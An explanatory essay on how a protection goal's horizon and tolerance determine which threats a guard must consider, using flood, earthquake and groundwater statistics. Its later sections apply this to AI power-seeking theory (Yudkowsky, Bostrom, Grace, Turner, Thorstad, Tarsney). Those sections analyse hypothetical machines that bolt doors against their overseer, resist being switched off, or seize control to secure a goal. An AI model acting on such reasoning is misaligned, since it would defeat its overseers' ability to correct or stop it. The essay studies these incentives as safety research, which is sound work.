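# How the duration of a protection goal affects which threats it must guard against

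## What a protection goal is and how its duration could matter

A protection goal is a goal of keeping a particular place or thing within a set of acceptable states for some period. For example, the goal might be to keep one greenhouse within a degree of 20°C. The greenhouse is the target, and whoever or whatever holds the goal is the guard. A guard may be a person, an institution or a machine. In this example, it could be a gardener or a heater wired to a thermostat.

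The instruction is incomplete until someone says how long it applies. If it applies for a day, the gardener checks the heater and the weather forecast and shuts the door. If it applies for 30 years, the heater will wear out more than once, the firm that sells the gas may go bankrupt, and at some point the street may well lose power for longer than the plants can survive. If it applies for ever, it is hard to say which threats the gardener can ignore. They would have to consider wars, the collapse of the electricity grid, and a change in property law that gives the land to somebody else. The greenhouse and the required temperature are the same in all three cases, but the longer instruction seems to require the gardener to worry about the state of the world as well.

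If a longer duration widens the range of threats a guard must consider, whoever sets the goal could keep the guard focused on immediate threats by making the term short, or short and renewable. If duration doesn't have that effect, an open-ended goal may be less alarming than it sounds, and a short one may be less safe.

The horizon is the period during which a failure of the target counts against the guard. It may have a fixed length or be indefinite, with no stated end. A renewable horizon is a fixed term, and when it ends someone decides whether to grant another, as a landlord does with a lease. A rolling horizon always covers the next fixed stretch of time, such as the coming twelve months. It moves forward as time passes, so the guard never gets closer to the end of the job.

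Tolerance is the largest acceptable probability of failure, either over the whole horizon or in each year. Someone has to choose it, as the United States government did in the 1960s when it based its flood insurance program on the flood that has a 1% chance of coming in any year. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) article *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the government chose that flood because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too much.

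A protection goal's horizon and tolerance together determine the guard's causal neighborhood, which is the set of threat sources, at any distance, that the guard cannot ignore. For the greenhouse with a one-day goal, this neighborhood may extend no farther than the nearest substation.

### Flint's optimizing systems

A greenhouse with a heater and a thermostat returns to a certain state when something disturbs it. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint tried to describe in physical terms what such systems have in common. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if something pushes it on the way down. The greenhouse also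 qualifies because it returns to 20°C whether it starts at 12°C or 27°C.

Flint's definition of an optimizing system is narrower than the definition of a protection goal in one respect. He considers Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and concludes that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system because a water molecule that got out would have no tendency to return. A protection goal requires only that the target stay within the acceptable states, whether a barrier holds it there or a mechanism brings it back. A guard can therefore use passive barriers such as thick insulation, which keeps a greenhouse warm without correcting any change in temperature.

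"All optimization basins have a finite extent," Flint writes. A ball placed outside the valley rolls somewhere else or stays where it is. Flint says a system dies when it leaves its own basin. The greenhouse's basin is finite too. If hail breaks three panes and there is spare glass in the shed, the temperature recovers by evening, but it doesn't recover if the building burns down.

A guard must also count threats to itself among the threats to its target. Flint imagines adding a robot to the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over obstacles that would have stopped it, so the system withstands many more kinds of disturbance. But a cut wire or a single flipped bit in the robot's memory can disable it or even reverse its goal, a weakness the ball and valley alone did not have. For the gardener, the threats over 30 years include poor health and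 loss of salary.

The definition contains no duration. Flint recognizes the objection that any system sealed off from the rest of the world eventually runs down, as its power source gives out and then its materials decay. He does not think this is very serious, since engineers call a heat regulator a heat regulator without adding a caveat about the heat death of the universe. He still suggests either stipulating a power source outside the system and analyzing everything on the condition that it exists, or saying that the system tends towards its target up to some time T.

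The first repair leaves out a large part of a guard's problem, because the outside power source is one of the things a 30-year gardener has reason to worry about. The second lets us state the horizon but doesn't explain what changes as T grows. The underlying concept, an optimizing system, also still has no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, a page from the field of agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems). The page suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of the path a system takes.

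The definition also leaves open which perturbations count. A review posted beneath Flint's essay calls the words about perturbations redundant, because a system still tends to return as long as a disturbance leaves it inside its basin. That seems right, but a gardener still needs to know which disturbances to expect. In Flint's example of builders working on a house, the builders live in a closed chamber with their food, lighting and power source inside, so no distant event can affect them. A real greenhouse is connected to the outside by cables and gas pipes, so distant events can affect it. Working out which disturbances matter there requires knowing how often they occur and over how long a period they count.

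### The chance of at least one event

The threat rate, λ, is the average number of events per year that would break the protected state if nobody did anything. For a once-a-century event, λ is 0.01. The gaps between events can vary widely. In a thousand years of river records, USGS would expect about ten "100-year floods", some 15 years apart or less and others more than 150 years apart.

Suppose that the rate stays constant and that the events are independent of one another. Cut the horizon T into N short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/N, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λT/N)^N. As the slices get thinner, this approaches e^(−λT). The probability of at least one event within the horizon is therefore

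P = 1 − e^(−λT).

USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* derives the same expression from the Poisson law, the standard description of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events over a period is n, the chance of none is e^(−n).

For a once-a-century event, the formula gives a chance of about 0.003% for a single day, 1% for a year, 26% for 30 years and over 99.99% for 1,000 years. The 30-year figure is familiar in American housing as the chance that a home in the 100-year floodplain floods at least once during a 30-year mortgage. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), gives 10% for ten years, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100, so the event is not certain even over a full century. Multiplying percentages to cover longer periods quickly becomes inaccurate. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* warns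 against treating a 10% chance in 50 years as a 100% chance in 500, when the chance over 500 years is roughly two in three.

Now turn the formula round. Let ε be the tolerance for the whole horizon. A threat is small enough to ignore if 1 − e^(−λT) is no larger than ε, which means that λ is no larger than −ln(1 − ε)/T. For small ε this is very nearly

cut-off rate = ε/T.

Below that rate the guard may ignore a threat. In the earthquake agency's worked example, a tolerance of 5% over 50 years gives one event in 975 years by the exact formula and one in 1,000 by the short one. With the tolerance held at 1%, the cut-off for the greenhouse falls like this:

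| Horizon | Chance of at least one once-a-century event | Threats a guard with a 1% tolerance may ignore |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.003% | rarer than once in 100 days |
| One year | 1% | rarer than once in 100 years |
| 30 years | 26% | rarer than once in 3,000 years |
| 1,000 years | over 99.99% | rarer than once in 100,000 years |

If a protection goal has no end date, the annual probability below which a threat can be ignored falls to zero. Seismologists do the same calculation for buildings. USGS keeps the accepted risk at 10% and lengthens the exposure from 50 years to 100 and then 250. The event a designer must plan for then changes from one expected about every 475 years to one expected every 949 years and then every 2,373.

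Tolerance and horizon are largely interchangeable. By the agency's figures, shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years is practically the same as shaking with a 10% chance in 250 years. So a goal with a short horizon may still have to guard against rare threats. A gardener who accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of failure during a single day has to consider events that happen about once in 2,700 years. These are nearly as rare as the events that the gardener with a 30-year horizon and a 1% tolerance must consider.

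A guard must also add up the rates of separate threats, as USGS does with the yearly rates of earthquakes that could shake the same site. A hundred independent threats, each just under the cut-off for a 1% tolerance, together give a 63% chance of at least one failure. The guard can use the cut-off to sort individual threats at first, but the combined rate of all the threats it ignores must also stay below the cut-off.

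A gardener whose one-day term is renewed every evening for 30 years faces the same 26% chance of a once-a-century event as a gardener with a single 30-year term. But the chance on each day is 0.003%, so someone who plans only for that day and tolerates a 1% risk has no reason to consider the event.

All this assumes that the rate is constant. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* describes the alternative, a renewal model, in which the probability of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one. Rates can also change over time for other reasons. For example, paving over a river basin changes the size of its once-a-century flood.

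A long horizon requires knowing the rates of rare events, which are also the hardest to estimate. USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* gives an 85% chance of another deep earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more under Puget Sound within 50 years. It bases this on the earthquakes of 1949, 1965 and 2001, which came 16 and 36 years apart, or 26 on average. Even though such earthquakes are relatively frequent, having only three makes the estimate less precise than it looks. A century of records is too short to measure the rate of once-in-3,000-year events, so the guard has to infer it from geology or a model, or guess.

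### Processes that need time to arrive

Duration also matters because some harms are slow, and a goal that ends before they can occur doesn't need to guard against them. A steel frame, for example, takes decades to rust through. Giving this harm a yearly rate makes little sense, because it is nearly impossible in the first week and nearly certain late in the frame's life. Of the one-day and 30-year gardeners, only the second needs to plan for it.

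In England, the Environment Agency uses groundwater travel times to map protection zones around the wells, boreholes and springs that supply drinking water. The inner zone covers the ground from which water below the water table takes up to 50 days to reach the source. The outer zone extends to a travel time of 400 days, with a minimum radius of 250 or 500 metres depending on how much water people draw, according to the official dataset *Source Protection Zones Merged*. The third zone covers the whole area needed to support the supply.

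If a village needs a well for only 50 days, a spill outside the inner zone on the first day cannot reach it through the groundwater in time, though an earlier spill could, since it is already on its way. If the village needs the well for 400 days, the spills that matter may lie anywhere in the outer zone, and if it needs the well permanently, they may lie anywhere in the catchment. In this case, a longer horizon brings in more distant sources because pollution has more time to reach the well. For pollution that travels with the groundwater, this widening stops at the edge of the catchment.

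The agency chose the 400 days as the time needed to delay, dilute and weaken pollutants that degrade slowly, and did not have such temporary wells in mind. Distance therefore weakens the harm somewhat as well as delaying it. A harm can also be slow without travelling any distance, like the rust that starts in the greenhouse frame itself.

A long-lasting protection goal must also guard against threats that nobody listed at the start. The Environment Agency first published its method for drawing the zones in 1996 and updated it in 2009. Since then, the zones have become more relevant to onshore oil and gas exploration and to large building projects such as the high-speed railway HS2, according to the agency's *Manual for the production of Groundwater Source Protection Zones*.

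### The argument in premises

The worry about the greenhouse that must stay warm for ever can now take the form of an argument.

1. A longer horizon lowers the cut-off rate, so the guard has to reckon with rarer threats.
2. Rarer threats tend to start farther away from the target.
3. The guard cannot neutralise those threats at the target.

Therefore a guard with a long enough horizon must attend to distant sources, and perhaps act on them.

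Premise 1 is the arithmetic above, and it holds when the tolerance is stated over the whole horizon. If the tolerance is yearly, the cut-off stays the same however long the duty lasts. The premise depends on a rate, a duration and a probability, but not on how far away a threat begins. A once-in-5,000-years threat to the greenhouse might be a war on another continent that cuts off the gas or a sinkhole under the potting bench, and Premise 1 puts both on the list of threats to guard against.

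The rarest earthquake shaking at a site tends to come from nearby sources. Seismologists use deaggregation to split the total hazard at a site by the size and distance of the earthquakes that contribute to it. Halchuk, Adams and colleagues did this for Montréal and Vancouver in *Deaggregation of NBCC 2015 Seismic Hazard for Selected Canadian Cities*, at four levels of probability, from 40% in 50 years down to the 2% in 50 years of Canada's national building code. As the probability fell, the earthquakes that dominated the peak shaking were larger and closer to the city. *Geographic deaggregation of seismic hazard in the United States* reports the same general pattern for seven cities, from Los Angeles to Boston. Shaking weakens as it travels, so the most violent and rarest shaking mostly needs a nearby source, while moderate shaking can come from a mid-sized earthquake nearby or a great one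 far away.

Mainland Portugal may be an exception, because its rarest strong shaking may come mainly from large earthquakes offshore, though seismologists dispute that result. The target's weak points also matter a great deal. Tall buildings respond to slower vibrations than low ones do, and slower vibrations carry farther. For the same 2% chance in 50 years, Halchuk and colleagues put the mean distance of the earthquakes contributing to Montréal's shaking at 29 kilometres for vibrations with a period of 0.2 seconds and 111 kilometres for a period of 10 seconds.

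So premise 2 needs separate support, which the case of earthquakes doesn't provide. One possible reason to believe it is that people have mostly dealt with the frequent local threats already, because they have experienced them. Another is that wars, grid collapses and changes of government affect many targets at once, so for any given target they usually start somewhere else. Both reasons are plausible for a greenhouse on a public grid, but how widely they hold depends on the target and what it needs from outside.

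Premise 3 is about the guard's means. The natural objection to it is that the guard can use a buffer, a local stock or barrier that preserves the target for a given time, or up to a given load, whatever the distant cause. A generator with two weeks of fuel keeps the greenhouse powered through any power cut of up to two weeks, whether a storm brought down the lines, an enemy bombed them or the power company failed to pay its staff. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that for some threats no affordable buffer is large enough.

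### Attending, defending locally, acting at the source

The argument's conclusion combines three things that a guard can do separately. The guard can attend to a distant source, which means knowing about it and following what it does. It can defend locally by strengthening the target, or putting a buffer beside it, against whatever arrives. It can also act at the source by changing the distant cause.

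Structural engineers consider earthquakes that could start far from a building, but they respond by putting more steel in its frame, not by trying to stop the fault from moving. The American hazard maps they use cover possible earthquakes of every magnitude at every distance from a site, including those on faults tens of miles away. USGS helps keep building codes current with these maps, and more than 20,000 cities, counties and local governments use those codes.

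Groundwater officials do some of each. The Environment Agency's *Groundwater source protection zones (SPZs)* lists two uses of its approach, which are to put pollution prevention measures in place in high-risk areas and to monitor the activities of nearby potential polluters. Monitoring a petrol store is an example of attending to a threat. Making the owner line the tank is acting at the source, even if the source is only a few hundred metres away. A water company that filters the water from its borehole defends locally, and can do so without knowing which tank leaked.

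A gardener with a greenhouse could respond to a distant threat in all three ways. Reading about the state of the power grid is attending to a distant source, and then buying a generator is defending against it at the target. Acting at the source would mean getting a say in how the power company runs its network. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support attending to the source, because the gardener needs some idea of how long power cuts last to choose the size of a fuel tank. Acting at the source also requires premise 3, and the gardener must have some means of influencing the company and prefer that to moving the plants or accepting a higher chance of losing them.

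## A thought experiment: a machine told to keep a cauldron full

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron for him. The broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, and the workshop floods. Mickey tries to destroy the broom, but it repairs itself, and soon many brooms are carrying water. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the story to show how hard it is to give a machine a job that it will treat as finished.

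Yudkowsky calls a goal a Task if a machine can achieve it completely with limited effort, in a limited time, and by changing only a limited region of space. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a Task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and at any future time, and more effort always yields more paperclips.

### Filling the cauldron by one o'clock

Filling one cauldron sounds like a Task. It's unclear in the cartoon whether Mickey set a deadline, so Yudkowsky adds one of 1 pm. Suppose the broom scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full by then and 0 otherwise, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. The order concerns one cauldron, only events before 1 pm count, and no outcome can score higher than a full cauldron.

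The broom still floods the workshop. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 100% because the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory wrong, even when the cauldron looks full. Suppose the broom puts the probability at 99.99%, and another bucket would raise it to 99.991%. The score has no penalty for using more water or effort, so the broom pours the bucket, then another for the same reason. The 1 pm deadline limits how long this goes on, but the broom works as hard as it can until then.

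Yudkowsky proposes a different decision rule, under which the broom carries out a policy with at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron to at least 90%. Once the broom has found such a policy, it has no reason to look for a better one. In the terms used for the greenhouse, the rule sets a tolerance of 5%. The task already had a deadline, so the broom stops pouring because of the tolerance.

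The rule doesn't forbid excess. The broom might happen to flood the workshop, since that also leaves the cauldron at least 90% full, and it could destroy the world at five past one without breaking the rule. The machine's parts also need limits. If one subroutine tries to improve memory use as far as possible, the machine still has an open-ended goal within it, even though its overall goal is bounded.

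### From filling to keeping full

A broom that has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm can still succeed if someone kicks the cauldron over at 12:20, because it can fill it again. Suppose instead that the cauldron is full at noon and the broom has a protection goal, which is to keep it at least 90% full throughout the time horizon with a probability of at least 95%. The spill at 12:20 then counts as a failure even if the broom refills the cauldron.

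Under the finite-horizon formula, the broom can ignore a single threat if the threat's rate multiplied by the horizon is at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. For an order that runs until 1 pm, this means it can ignore a threat that occurs no more than about once every 20 hours. It can't ignore more frequent threats, which are things that go wrong in the workshop nearly every day, such as an apprentice taking water from the cauldron to wash the floor.

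For a one-year order, the cut-off is about once in 20 years. The broom now has to consider a frost that cracks the iron, a drought that dries up the well, the sorcerer coming home and wanting his cauldron back, and its own bristles wearing out.

Evaporation also becomes a threat when the order lasts a year. Suppose the cauldron is 50 centimetres deep and loses 2 millimetres of water a day. It can lose 5 centimetres before it is less than 90% full, which takes 25 days. Evaporation therefore can't make the one-hour order fail, but the one-year order will fail unless the broom tops up the water, which requires a working well.

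Most of these threats are still close to the workshop. The frost and the worn bristles are in the room, and the well is presumably in the yard. Only the drought covers a wide area, and it matters because the broom needs new water. A tight lid would remove most of that need by stopping the evaporation. So the longer order only weakly supports premise 2, that rarer threats tend to start farther away.

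Because the task has no end date, the broom can't ignore any threat, however rare. The iron may rust through, the building may collapse, an army may requisition the metal, a new government may confiscate the sorcerer's property, and the river that feeds the well may change course. The broom even has to plan for the Sun slowly getting brighter, which will eventually make the Earth too hot for liquid water.

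### Keeping it full for ever

Let Λ be the combined rate at which threats get past the broom's defences. If Λ stays constant, the chance that the cauldron stays full until time T is e^(−ΛT). Suppose the broom fails only once in 1,000 years on average. It then has a 99.9% chance of keeping the cauldron full for a year, 90% for a century, 37% for 1,000 years and 0.005% for 10,000 years. The chance falls below the required 95% after 51 years.

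With a failure rate of once in a million years, the broom could meet the 95% standard for about 51,000 years. But for any constant failure rate Λ above zero, however small, the chance of success tends to zero as the duration grows.

The broom can meet the order only if the rate keeps falling. If Λ(t) is the rate at time t, the chance that the cauldron stays full for ever is

P = e^(−H), where H = ∫₀^∞ Λ(t) dt.

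H is the total hazard the cauldron will ever face. For P to be at least 95%, H can be no more than about 0.051. A steady threat rate of 1% a year would reach that limit in just over five years.

Suppose the rate at which threats get past the broom's defences starts at 1% a year and falls by the same proportion every year. To stay within the allowance, it has to fall by about 18% a year, which means halving every three and a half years. After a century, the rate would have to be down to about one breach in 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, and it would have to keep falling.

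A slower decline may not be enough. Suppose the rate again starts at 1%, but falls to half of that after one year, a tenth after nine years and a hundredth after 99. The rate approaches zero, but the total hazard grows without limit, so the chance of success also approaches zero, though very slowly. It falls below 95% after about 168 years and is still 87% after a million years.

The order is therefore impossible to carry out if even one threat occurs at a constant rate that the broom can't reduce. Large asteroid impacts might be such a threat. Spare cauldrons in other countries wouldn't help, because the order is to protect this particular cauldron.

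A broom with the order "95% for ever" must therefore make all the hazards shrink permanently, including distant ones, or conclude that it can't meet the order. The 95% rule doesn't specify what the broom should do if no policy is good enough. It could report the problem and stop. If it instead tries to get as close to 95% as possible, it is a maximizer again. In any world where some hazard stays constant, every policy has zero chance of keeping the cauldron full for ever, so the broom's choices would depend entirely on the worlds, however improbable, in which permanent safety is possible.

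The order is impossible to meet because its tolerance for failure covers an endless period. If the broom must instead have at least a 95% chance of keeping the cauldron full in each year, the cut-off stays at about once in 20 years. The broom can meet that standard year after year, provided someone refills the cauldron after a failure and the order continues.

### Discounting as a soft horizon

An order with no end date can also give less weight to moments further in the future. Suppose the broom gives a moment t years from now a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, a full cauldron 14 years from now counts about half as much as one today, and a full cauldron 93 years from now counts less than 1% as much.

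Now suppose a threat with rate λ would destroy the cauldron for good. Without the threat, the total discounted value of keeping the cauldron full is ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) dt, which equals 1/ρ. With it, there is only a probability of e^(−λt) that the cauldron is still there after t years, so the total value falls to 1/(λ + ρ). The share of the value that the threat takes away is

1 − ρ/(λ + ρ) = λ/(λ + ρ).

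This share is the weight that the threat has for the broom.

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a once-a-century threat | Weight of a once-in-1,000-years threat | Weight of a once-in-10,000-years threat | Threats with a weight below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% | rarer than once in 380 years |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% | rarer than once in 1,900 years |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | rarer than once in 19,000 years |

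As the discount rate approaches zero, the weight of every threat approaches 100%, which is the endless case again.

The formula also gives the chance that the threat arrives before the order ends, if the order could end at any moment at an average rate of ρ per year. A 5% discount rate thus works like an order that could end at any time and lasts 20 years on average. This horizon is soft, because no threat drops out on a particular date. A disaster in year 30 still has a weight of 22%, whereas a broom with a fixed 20-year term could ignore it.

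AI researchers usually work with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes each future step count γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and if it is close to 1, the distant future matters nearly as much as the present. To convert γ into a horizon, we need to know how long a step takes. With γ at 0.99, the weight halves every 69 steps, which is about a minute if a step takes a second and most of a lifetime if it takes a year.

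### Checking a job that looks finished

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes the overworking broom's problem in a far more capable machine, one told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the machine might keep recounting, because it can't rule out that it has miscounted or that its memories are false. Each check lowers the chance of a mistake, but never to zero. A machine with no other goals has no reason not to build more equipment for still more checks. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on the book, suggests looking for better ways to specify limited goals, so that a request for ten paperclips doesn't amount to a request for the whole universe.

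A job can also be so urgent that gathering resources gets in the way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, you would wait longer. Something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

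The example is convincing until the milk arrives. After that, the machine may still assign a tiny probability to having failed to deliver it. "As soon as possible" sets no deadline, so if the machine did fail, delivering the milk late would still be better than never delivering it. The machine therefore has a reason to keep checking. The order "bring milk within the next ten minutes" avoids this, since checking after ten minutes can't change whether the machine succeeded. The same is true of an order to make a million paperclips today, once the day is over. Before the deadline, however, a maximizer may still put in enormous effort.

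Some defenders of narrow goals argue that even a goal that repeats every year can be safe. Suppose a machine is told to make exactly ten million paperclips a year. It could very slightly reduce the risk of a miscount by taking over the planet's resources and using them for checks. But that might cause a geological disaster or provoke people to fight back, perhaps successfully. It might even anger a god, if there is one. Any of these could disrupt next year's production, and the defenders argue that after thousands of recounts, each is more likely than a remaining mistake. To meet next year's target, the machine would then do better to stop counting and leave the planet alone.

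This argument is weaker for a protection goal. Suppose the broom could remove a threat to the cauldron permanently, but the attempt has a probability q of destroying the cauldron straight away. If it does nothing, the discounted value of the cauldron is 1/(λ + ρ). If it makes the attempt, the expected value is (1 − q)/ρ. Leaving all other threats and costs aside, the attempt is worthwhile if

q < λ/(λ + ρ).

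So the weight of a threat is also the largest risk a maximizing broom would take to get rid of it. To remove a once-in-1,000-years threat, the broom would accept a 2% chance of immediate ruin at a discount rate of 5%, and a 50% chance at a rate of 0.1%. With no discounting and no end date, it would accept any risk short of certain ruin. If only the coming year counted, it would accept at most a 0.1% chance.

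The paperclip argument works because a few more recounts make the chance of a mistake tiny, so it isn't worth taking large risks to reduce it further. The threats to a cauldron don't shrink this way. A once-in-1,000-years flood is just as likely next year however often the broom checks the water level, and over a long horizon it may be worth taking a large risk to prevent it. Caring about future years gives a machine reason both to avoid reckless measures and to make those years secure.

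### Do short goals remove the incentive to gain power?

Bostrom's wider claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue many of the same means, such as their own survival and more resources. Some researchers propose giving AI systems short horizons because short-term goals might remove the incentive to pursue these means, if that incentive depends on having a long horizon.

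Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that maximizing a goal gives an agent reason to alter the universe drastically only if it cares enough about outcomes very far in the future. A person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better chess. Grace adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may be little economic incentive to train AI systems with very long-term goals. She allows that training for fairly short-term goals could still produce long-term ones.

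The chess player has no use for extra resources because they would take too long to become useful. Similarly, a broom whose order ends at 1 pm can't benefit from a reservoir that takes five years to build, but it can benefit from spending ten seconds bolting the door so that Mickey can't interfere. So a short horizon rules out slow ways of gaining control, but not fast ones. How much control a machine can gain quickly depends on the machine and where it is. A one-hour limit restricts it less if it can do in minutes what takes people years.

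An early mathematical model of power-seeking has an end date too. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes how Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided an imaginary universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them over a finite number of steps. The agent loses nothing by draining a region it has no interest in, and strictly prefers to do so if the resources are more useful elsewhere. The steps could be of any length, so the model doesn't show that a ten-minute goal would lead to this behavior. But it does show that an end date alone doesn't prevent it if the agent can use the resources in time.

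Grace also gives an example in which the duration matters less than how the machine pursues its goal. She imagines a series of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, ranging from an ordinary thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire. Real systems can't be perfect maximizers because the computation is intractable, and Grace thinks many could make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. An ordinary thermostat may have no end date and still do nothing to protect the electricity grid. A longer horizon changes a guard's behavior only if the guard can look for rarer threats and act on them.

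Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include the horizon directly in their mathematics. Their agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each one. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from that state. R(s) is the reward for the state itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it already is. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

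In their small example, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down permanently. Each room has two places that the agent can move between. It can stay in either place indefinitely in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it must leave one of the two after a single step.

Turner and colleagues draw the reward for each state at random from between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room a power of 2/3, whatever the discount factor γ. The place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, but this falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Over one step, each room offers a choice between two places, so the right-hand room has an advantage only if the agent cares about being able to stay where it likes best.

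When γ is exactly 0, the agent picks the next state with the highest reward, so it is equally likely to go left or right. It ignores the better options that one room would give it later.

The theorem that Turner and colleagues prove about keeping options open leaves room for the horizon to matter, although Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it holds for every γ below 1. Under the theorem, entering the region with more options is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning the rewards as entering the one with fewer. This allows a tie, which is what the agent with γ at 0 produces. Turner and colleagues limit their stronger claim to agents that care about the distant future. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

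The horizon can also change which kind of power is useful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents that discount heavily might tend to accumulate short-term power, while very patient agents might tend to accumulate long-term power. In a predictable environment, when the discount factor γ is 0, the action that seeks the most power leads to the state with the most possible next states. When γ is 1, staying put seeks as much power as any other action. Such an agent loses nothing by delaying and can still reach later whatever it can reach now, so a longer horizon can also favor waiting.

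Thorstad argues that the theorem supports much less than the conjecture. An agent that avoids shutdown in order to keep its options open need not try to take everyone else's resources, and Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for that further step. Thorstad also varies their example by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave.

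If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, at every discount rate. If agents really would go, designers could avoid the danger by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting the available states tells us little about what an agent will do. Either way, an agent's interest in the outside world depends on what it values, not only on whether it cares about the distant future.

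Thorstad's other objection is that the theorem compares many ways of shuffling the rewards, while any particular agent has only one set of values. We know the broom's goal, so we can find out whether it has a reason to avoid being switched off by asking how long the cauldron would stay full without it. With the evaporation rate from before and no other threats, it would stay full for 25 days. Evaporation therefore gives the broom no reason to resist under a one-day order, but it does under a one-year order unless someone else tops up the water or puts a lid on the cauldron.

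Another objection is that theorems like Turner's assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards over time, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A protection goal may not fit that assumption. Suppose the cauldron stays full for 364 days and runs dry on the last day of the year. If the broom receives an equal reward for each day the cauldron is full, it gets 364/365 of the possible total, but if the order was to keep the cauldron full without a break, it has failed.

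Tarsney instead studies agents that make a finite series of choices and care only about the final outcome. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that some forms of power are useful for most goals, but also that we can't always say which of two situations gives an agent more power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will mainly want protection against the few worst ones, while one that is unhappy with most outcomes will want the power to make the few good ones more likely.

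How much the broom must do to keep the cauldron full depends on how long the cauldron must stay full. Over an hour, nearly everything that could plausibly happen leaves it full, so the broom only has to prevent a few accidents. But almost any course of events would leave it empty at some point in a million years, so the broom would have to bring about one of the rare ones in which the cauldron stays full.

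Tarsney concludes that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless seeking it has large downsides or they can already expect a very good result without it. How good a result they can expect depends partly on how long the goal lasts. A broom that fails once in 1,000 years on average has a 99.9% chance of keeping the cauldron full for a year, so even complete control over the world could add only 0.1 percentage points. Over 1,000 years, its chance falls to 37%, and complete control could add up to 63 points.

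A broom that maximizes its chance of success would still seek the extra 0.1 percentage points if doing so had no downside. A broom that needs only a 95% chance already exceeds that for a one-year order, so it has no reason to seek more control, but it falls 58 points short for a 1,000-year order.

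## Keeping nuclear fuel cool when the power grid fails

The operators of a nuclear power station also have to keep a vessel full of water, even after they shut the reactor down. Shutdown ends the chain reaction, but the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying and releasing heat. As a rule of thumb, this heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% after an hour and a little under 0.5% after a day. A large reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 13 megawatts after a day, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

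Operators later move the used fuel into a deep pool, where it needs active cooling for several more years. The protection goal is to keep the fuel cool and under water, and the guard is the company that runs the plant. The goal's horizon is as long as fairly fresh fuel remains on the site, which is decades for a working plant.

The cooling pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators start. If they fail too, the plant has lost all its alternating current, which is called a station blackout. Batteries can then run instruments and valves, and many plants also have pumps driven by the reactor's own steam that can cool the core for some hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that a blackout that outlasts these systems could damage the core.

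A spent fuel pool allows more time. According to the NRC's *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2012), its water typically keeps the fuel covered for a week or more after cooling stops, and diesel-driven fire pumps can add more water. American plants typically store enough diesel to run their emergency generators for three to seven days. The batteries, pool water and stored diesel are all buffers that last for hours or days.

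### From a few hours to "indefinitely"

An early American study of reactor accidents found that a station blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of the two plants it examined. According to the NRC's *Station Blackout*, this finding and doubts about the reliability of diesel generators led the agency to list blackouts as an unresolved safety issue in 1979 and to publish a rule on them in June 1988.

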